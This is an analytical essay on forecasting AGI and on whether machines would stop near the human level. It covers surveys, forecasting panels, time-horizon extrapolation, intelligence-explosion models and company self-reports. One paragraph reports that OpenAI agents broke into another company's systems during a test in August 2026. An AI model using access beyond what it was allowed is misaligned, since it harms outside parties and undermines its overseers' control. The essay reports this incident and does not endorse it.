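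Sarma and colleagues also blame the wording, but their RAND review quotes the wrong definition. They say this survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Müller and Bostrom (2025) used that much easier test in a survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would pass it by some time between 2040 and 2050, and today's researchers give a similar date for a far stricter test.

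Neither of the two dates is a better guide to what researchers really think, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers into a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Both tests require more than human-level general intelligence. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI Impacts Survey*, "every task" includes physical ones, and the machine has to be cheaper as well as better. A machine could think as well as any person and still fail because a robot that could do plumbing cost too much.

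Researchers give much earlier dates when the test is easier. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% within three to five. The sample is small and may not be typical, but about two-thirds of it expected AGI by about 2031, while the larger surveys put something that sounds much like it in the 2040s or later.

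### A panel and a crowd

Surveys question many researchers once, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel new questions every month. The panel consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments).

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when an AI system would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be for sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

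These dates apply only if most panel members agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it does happen, experts give a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% for those years, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

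Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who chooses to make them. Its main question on AGI requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on written tests of knowledge and programming. AI models passed the written tests some time ago, but assembling the car is harder because it requires dexterous robots.

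The crowd's median date fell from about 2070 in 2020 to around 2030 by early 2025. By early 2026 it had moved later, to about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. Language models had improved a great deal in the meantime. Towards the end of 2025, some well-known forecasters also moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, who moved his from about 2027 to about 2030.

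Metaculus forecasters have a good record on short-term questions that have already resolved, but if their forecasts about 2032 are badly wrong, it won't show for several years. The platform also needs a test that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues suspect that checkable tests are easier than what most people mean by AGI, which would make the forecast dates too early.

### How a doubling time becomes a date

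The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, relies more on measurements. Its original model used METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the date at which it reaches any required length is

starting date + doubling time × log₂(required length / present length)

Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. If a machine needs a horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, to replace a software engineer, getting there from 16 hours requires a 125-fold increase, or just under seven doublings. At one doubling every four months, which is close to recent estimates, that would take 28 months, until July 2028. At the average rate for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every seven months, it would take until spring 2030.

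| Required task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | summer 2029 | spring 2032 |

Making the task ten times as long adds only 13 months to the forecast at the faster rate. People who accept the trend can therefore disagree strongly about how hard the target is and still roughly agree on the date.

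Forecasters may disagree about the shape of the trend. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting from four months, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in the summer of 2029. The early measurements fit a constant rate of doubling and a slowly accelerating one about equally well.

The project's members share these doubts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the weaknesses of their original method "huge". They do not know which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be, and they consider the dispute about acceleration unresolved. They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is well short of AGI, and forecasting AGI requires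 further steps in the model and further assumptions.

They now prefer to measure "uplift", meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast today, the remainder would be 0.5, and four doublings would raise it to 8, an uplift of 9. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but engineers are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. A third version of the model extrapolates AI revenue. With all these changes, the project's dates in August 2026 were slightly earlier than in its previous update.

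### A forecast that ignores progress

Tom Davidson asked what someone should expect if they knew almost nothing about AI except that people had been trying to build it since 1956. His *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, treats each year of research as a trial that might succeed. Each failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, so the estimated chance of success in the next year falls slightly.

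Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/*m*, and *n* years have since passed without success. Under Davidson's simplest rule, the chance of success within the next *k* years is

*k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

Davidson set *m* at 300 after considering how often ambitious research programmes succeed and how often technologies transform the world. After 70 years without success, the formula gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 (24/393). When he also counted growth in researchers and computing power as more trials, his own central estimate was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

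These numbers are far below the others because the method deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. The formula counts a year in which models went from failing school algebra to winning olympiad medals the same as a year with no progress. Davidson offered the method as a starting point, to be adjusted using other evidence.

### Where the rarity argument would enter

In Davidson's method, someone who believed that the rarity of intelligence in evolution made AGI harder to engineer would choose a larger *m*. Raising *m* from 300 to 1,000 lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2050 from 6% to 2%.

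The rarity argument can affect a survey, panel or crowd forecast only through the judgement of individuals. A researcher who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky may give a later date, or a higher chance that AGI never arrives, but the published median doesn't show this. Models based on computation can include the argument by giving weight to the amount of computation that evolution used. The simple time-horizon model leaves it out, because its only inputs are a starting point, a rate and a target. Someone who believes intelligence is rare would have to argue that the target is infinitely far away or that the trend will stop.

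Forecasters are mostly justified in leaving out the argument from evolution when they consider abilities that researchers can measure. How hard it was for intelligence to evolve is only indirect evidence of how hard it is to engineer. Engineers have made rapid progress on mathematics and programming, and their results are much better evidence about those subjects.

Nobody can be sure how far machines still have to go to reach the human level. A trend in measured abilities tells us little about abilities that the tests leave out, such as learning from a year in a job, and it can't show whether present methods will stall before they reach the human level. Forecasters still need some initial opinion on those questions, and those who use models that assume no stall have adopted a very confident one without saying so.

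Leaving out the possibility of a stall can have a moderate effect on the forecast date. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that present methods will stall, and thinks the progress since 2023 was three times as likely if they won't. Her probability of a stall falls to 25%. Her overall chance of AGI then reaches 50% in the year when the trend model reaches 67%, since three-quarters of 67% is 50%. If the model reaches 50% in 2030 and 67% in 2033, allowing for a stall makes her median date three years later. The effect would be far larger for someone who still put the chance of a stall above 50%, because the trend could never bring her overall chance of AGI to 50%.

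If human-level intelligence rarely evolves, that would be one reason to expect AI progress to stall, but not the best one, because engineers may not have to repeat whichever step was unlikely in evolution. The weaknesses of current models are more direct evidence that progress could stall.

### The record so far

Early predictions of human-level AI were often badly wrong. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Others were more cautious and have turned out to be right. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (2019) recounts that when Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series in London in 1972, most thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away.

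Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions and found that expert predictions looked no different from non-expert predictions or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to predict that AGI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. The latest AI Impacts date was 18 years ahead, which is within that range, so a sceptic could fairly ask why today's forecasters should be believed.

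One answer to the claim that forecasters always place AGI 20 years ahead is that the pattern has changed. If it had held, the predicted date would have moved one year later every year. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date instead moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. The new date may still be wrong, but the respondents were evidently reacting to something other than the passage of time.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's progress on tests more often than they have overestimated it. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts in the field an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025.

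The current panel has made similar errors. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest task an AI could complete with 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also recorded a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so if mathematicians accept the proof announced in November 2026, that happened 14 years before the forecast date.

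The superforecasters have already changed their minds considerably. In 2022 they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In 2026 their answers to the new question implied about a 40% chance by 2047, though the two questions use different tests for AGI and the new test is hardly easier to pass.

Underestimating AI's progress on tests doesn't necessarily mean underestimating how soon AGI will arrive, though, because someone could predict the test scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether AI can do a whole job. In 2016, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, who also talk to patients, advise surgeons and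 deal with unusual cases.

No forecast of AGI has ever come true, so nobody has a track record on the question, which Sarma and colleagues consider the central weakness of AGI forecasting. A good record on short, well-defined questions may not carry over. Researchers know more about AI and superforecasters know more about forecasting, but there is no evidence about which knowledge matters more here. The review rates the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific year as a weak one. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and likewise finds that all of them moved their dates earlier and that none seems especially reliable.

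Even the general shift deserves a little less trust than the RAND review gives it, because the methods the review presents as independent evidence for the shift are not very independent. Metaculus users read METR's reports, panel members read Metaculus, and many of the model-builders know one another. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that people in the same social networks can make the same errors. They also had language models write most of their first draft. They checked that draft, but the misquoted survey definition is a reason to check the review against its original sources.

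### What company leaders say

Heads of AI companies generally expect human-level machines sooner than independent forecasters do. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of such claims.

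These leaders see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders do not. They also need to attract investors and staff, and predicting an early date helps with both. The technology companies that spend the most are often the ones that make the boldest predictions, and a company may invest only because it fears that a rival will get there first. So the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are investing may not be the independent support for early dates that some people take it to be.

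Like the chief executives, researchers are divided. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those in AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed, or people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to take jobs there, and interviews cannot show which explanation is right.

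### What the remaining disagreement is about

Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Some of the disagreement can be expressed in doublings of the time horizon.

**Reliability.** An employer may need a machine that succeeds 99% of the time, not 50%. On METR's curve, if success falls with task length at the rate used in the earlier example, the 99% horizon is one ninety-ninth of the 50% horizon. It would take 6.6 doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, or a little over two years at four months each and almost four years at seven. Messy real-world work adds a further delay, but only six to eight months at the faster rate if it makes tasks three or four times harder than METR's tests. These delays could explain the gap between a forecast of 2028 and one of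 2033, but not a forecast of 2060.

**Missing abilities.** Forecasters who give later dates usually think that longer tasks and larger models will not be enough. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, but two-thirds expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here, so at least some of them must expect the breakthrough soon. LeCun, who believes that language models don't understand the physical world well enough, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. Nobody has a good way to predict when someone will have a new idea, so forecasters who think one is necessary should give much wider ranges of dates than those who do not.

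Gains in machine ability have depended on growing supplies of chips, electricity, money and data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the available good public text between 2026 and 2032. Synthetic data may replace it, but no one knows how well.

The effect of a shortage of chips or power is easier to estimate. Suppose training computation grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit of it three times as effective, for combined growth of 15 times a year. Suppose also that the time horizon doubles whenever this combined quantity rises by a fixed factor. If growth in computation fell to 1.5 times a year, combined growth would fall to 4.5 times, and each doubling would take 1.8 times as long. The seven doublings in the example would then take about 50 months instead of 28, which moves the date from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The delay could be longer, because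 this estimate assumes that researchers can keep improving their methods at the same pace with fewer chips for experiments.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it had suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause on training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. According to a *Bloomberg* report on Insider.gr, Amodei had by then called for slower development. The report also quotes the Bloomberg analyst Michael Deng, who wrote that safety was becoming a more immediate limit on developing leading models.

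A two-week pause at one company hardly affects a forecast for 2030. If every leading developer stopped for a year, the trend model would predict three fewer doublings at the faster rate, so the longest task a machine could manage at the end of that year would be an eighth as long as it would have been without the pause. AGI might be delayed by less than a year, because chip factories would keep working and researchers could keep thinking. The delay could also be much longer if the pause became permanent.

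Few published dates allow for a long moratorium on AI development. In its question on high-level machine intelligence, AI Impacts tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a moratorium would not make their answer of 2042 wrong. The Metaculus question has no such condition, so its forecasters have to guess what governments and companies will do as well as what engineers can achieve. If the two dates move apart over the next few years, the reason may be politics rather than new evidence about how hard intelligence is to build.

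## Would machines stop near the human level?

Most forecasts of AGI estimate only when machines will match people. Whether machines then stay near that level depends on what limits them, and many of the limits on human intelligence are biological.

The human brain's size is limited because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain has to run on about 20 watts. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels about 300 kilometres in that time. A person also has only one lifetime to learn, and can pass on knowledge only by slowly teaching it.

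Engineers can enlarge a machine by adding chips, run it faster on better ones, copy it, and train its successor on what all the copies have done. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly 10¹³ tokens a day that those chips can generate by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI agent produces on a research task that would take a person up to a working day. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's systems.

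Some tasks have a ceiling that people already reach. No machine can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, because two careful players always draw. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and might find chaotic systems impossible to predict. But nobody has given a good reason why such ceilings should be at the human level for most tasks.

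A stronger reason to doubt that machines will surpass humans is that current models learn so much from people. A model that perfectly imitated human writing would write like a human, and experts may struggle to produce useful examples for a system that is already better than they are. Developers get around this by using reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answers. They had already used a similar method for the board game Go.

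### How Go programs passed people

In 2013, the best Go programs could beat a professional only with a head start of several stones. In October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. An improved version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals around the end of 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in all three games they played.

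AlphaGo first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days of practice, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Learning from people had evidently not limited how well a program could play.

Chess programs took much longer to cross the human range. One played in human tournaments at the level of a weak club player in 1967, but no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997. So even in board games, a machine that reaches ordinary human ability may take anywhere from a few years to several decades to pass the best humans.

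Go also suits machines unusually well. The rules are exact, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Running a hospital is different, because nobody can repeat the same decisions a million times to find out which were good.

Even in Go, the programs turned out to have weaknesses that an amateur could exploit. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for them in KataGo, which normally plays far above human level. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with a strategy that human amateurs can easily defeat. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, then used the strategy himself to win 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program.

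### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines would not stop at the human level. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

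Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that the argument assumes each increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 73rd successor is about a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine.

The result changes if the gains shrink. Suppose the first successor is 10% more intelligent than the original machine, the next 9% more intelligent than that, the next 8.1%, and so on, with each gain nine-tenths of the one before. The machines keep improving forever but never become three times as intelligent as the original.

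Researchers now express this condition as an equation. Let *A* be a measure of AI ability, and suppose that machines do all the research. *A* then rises at a rate of

*c* × *A*^(1 + *k*)

where *c* is a constant. Each time *A* doubles, its percentage growth rate is multiplied by 2^*k*. If *k* is above zero, every doubling is quicker than the last and growth runs away. If *k* is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is below zero, each doubling takes longer than the last.

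Chan and colleagues calculate *k* by taking a measure of how much extra progress comes from extra research effort and subtracting a measure of how quickly improvements become harder to find. Averaged over three areas of AI research, the estimates are 1.40 and 1.01, so *k* is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The researchers set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

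| Time taken by | *k* = 0.39 | *k* = 0 | *k* = −0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.4 months | 4.5 months | 51 months |
| All ten doublings | 18 months | 45 months | 17 years |

With *k* at 0.39, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues do not expect infinite progress, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They calculate that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

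The sign of *k* is uncertain. *k* is positive only if the ratio of the first number to the second is above 1, and in one of the three areas the 90% range for that ratio runs from 0.38 to 2.7. The data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding chips, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more computation.

In most of these models, *A* measures efficiency, or how little computation a system needs for a given task. It does not measure intelligence in the everyday sense either. If *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips, but they need not be any smarter. Ord therefore thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name.

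### What delays change

An improvement cannot speed up research until developers put it to use. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a model in which improvements arrive at random, but more often as ability rises. Chance alone makes the date of the explosion uncertain, but an explosion still requires *k* to be above zero.

A delay matters more, because in their model ability never becomes infinite if every improvement takes a fixed time to come into use, however short that time is. Growth can still be extraordinarily fast. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A system that had reached 100 times its starting efficiency would reach 10,000 times about six months later, and 100 million times about six months after that. Li and colleagues stress that these are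 illustrations, not forecasts.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls generation time, the time from one improvement to the next. He uses an example from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose machines take over making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years.

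Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months. After that, speed doubles every three months, or grows sixteenfold a year, until something else stops the growth. Ord finds a pattern like this plausible, with acceleration, then rapid but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

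The right delay depends on the kind of improvement. Large training runs can take three months or more, but developers can improve an existing model with a much shorter round of training, or rewrite the software around it in a day. Ord expects the quick methods to stop producing improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and that Chalmers offered very little. Chalmers pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad replies that a single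 example from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that gains will continue through many rounds of improvement.

**Ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that this happens because researchers solve the easiest problems first, so artificial researchers would not prevent it.

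But the equation already includes this effect. Chips kept improving for those four decades because companies hired more researchers, and automated research would add researchers without any hiring. The 1.01 in the estimate by Chan and colleagues represents the growing difficulty, and it is smaller than 1.40. That figure describes the past, however, and the problems could get harder faster in future. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and note the common complaint that agents take only the low-hanging fruit. If they do, agents will contribute less than their early successes suggest once the easy improvements are gone.

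If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. AI research has several possible bottlenecks, including long training runs, experiments that need chips, and decisions that only people make well. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but they consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

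A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one. The share of work that machines cannot do may also keep shrinking. If it fell from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit on the speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could start an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but nobody has measured which tasks will take longest to automate.

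Computers will eventually reach physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so manufacturers cannot keep shrinking them, and energy and materials impose limits too. But the human brain achieves human-level intelligence on very little power, which leaves a lot of room for machines that use far more. Nobody knows how far past the human level machines could get before reaching these limits, and an intelligence explosion could end early if the limits are close.

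**More computation brings smaller gains.** Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips grew 33 million-fold in 50 years, but hardly anybody would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

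Ord replies that the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds. This answer works well for games but poorly for weather, because a forecast that reaches one day further ahead is one day better on any ordinary scale. Ord's point is also a problem for people who predict an intelligence explosion, since it is unclear what "a thousand times as intelligent as a person" would mean without an agreed scale.

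Thorstad is right that past growth does not show that growth will last. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of accelerating growth to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, and the date passed with just over eight billion people alive. But Thorstad's objections concern how fast and how far machines could surpass us, and none of them implies that machines would stop at the human level.

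### How much AI research does AI do?

The clearest signs that AI is speeding up AI research come from AI companies' own reports. Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collect the main figures.

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
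| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as much (spring 2026) |
| Running time of OpenAI's research agents per human workday | not given | 3.1 workdays (mid-August 2026) |

"Leads" means that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was judging its own system, and it used its own measurements.

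Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is probably true, but it means outsiders cannot check the figures. The figures also measure activity better than progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code may not have made eight times as many useful improvements. And if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 35% faster. Claude also helps people with the other 74%, so the real gain could be larger.

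Estimates of the effect on overall progress differ widely. In spring 2026, staff at Anthropic reported that the Claude Mythos Preview model had made them about four times as productive. The company did not claim to have doubled its pace of progress, and estimated that AI would have to help roughly ten times as much to do that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough.

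Even the roughly doubled pace that METR reported at Anthropic in November is not yet an explosion. If AI makes progress twice as fast and the gain stops there, progress does not keep accelerating. For acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether this is happening. They use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by about 4, and gains of 9% by about 2.4.

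The feedback therefore seems too weak now, but it has been getting stronger. The 9% figure relies partly on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are unreliable. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not yet crossed the threshold but think the newest systems are probably approaching it. Their paper carries unusual weight because its authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. But they rely on Cunningham and colleagues for the threshold, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project is more confident. Its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence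 Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

AI progress has sped up before, probably because people found better methods. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. AI was writing little of the developers' code then. A future acceleration would therefore not by itself show that machines were improving themselves.

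### Many fields, every field or a wide margin

Machines can surpass people in many fields without an intelligence explosion. They already have in chess and Go, and they can prove some theorems that almost no mathematician could. More progress of the same kind should let them do the same in other fields, especially those where a computer can check the results.

Surpassing people in every field is harder, because it requires abilities that machines now lack, such as learning from a year in a job. *Epoch AI's Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, although Fable and Astra have the highest scores on its index. Continued progress might close these gaps without an intelligence explosion, if researchers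 find methods that work where feedback is slow or disputed.

An intelligence explosion might not close these gaps either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training more efficient, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Machines could quickly make each other extremely good at the narrow abilities while gaining much less at the broad ones. Ord similarly argues that even unlimited computation might not teach a system to do well at tasks where nobody can reliably score the answers.

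Machines would need an explosion to surpass people by a wide margin within a year or two, but not over a longer period. In the table of doubling times, a system becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 18 months if growth runs away, and in 45 months if growth is exponential. Steady progress for a few decades after machines reached the human level could therefore take them far beyond it.

Steady progress is not guaranteed, though. If chips, power or money run short, AI might have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress at its present pace.

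A company could also gain a large advantage over any human team by running millions of copies of its AI day and night, even if the AI were no cleverer than the company's best researcher. The copies would be most useful on problems that can be divided into many parts, and much less useful when each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.
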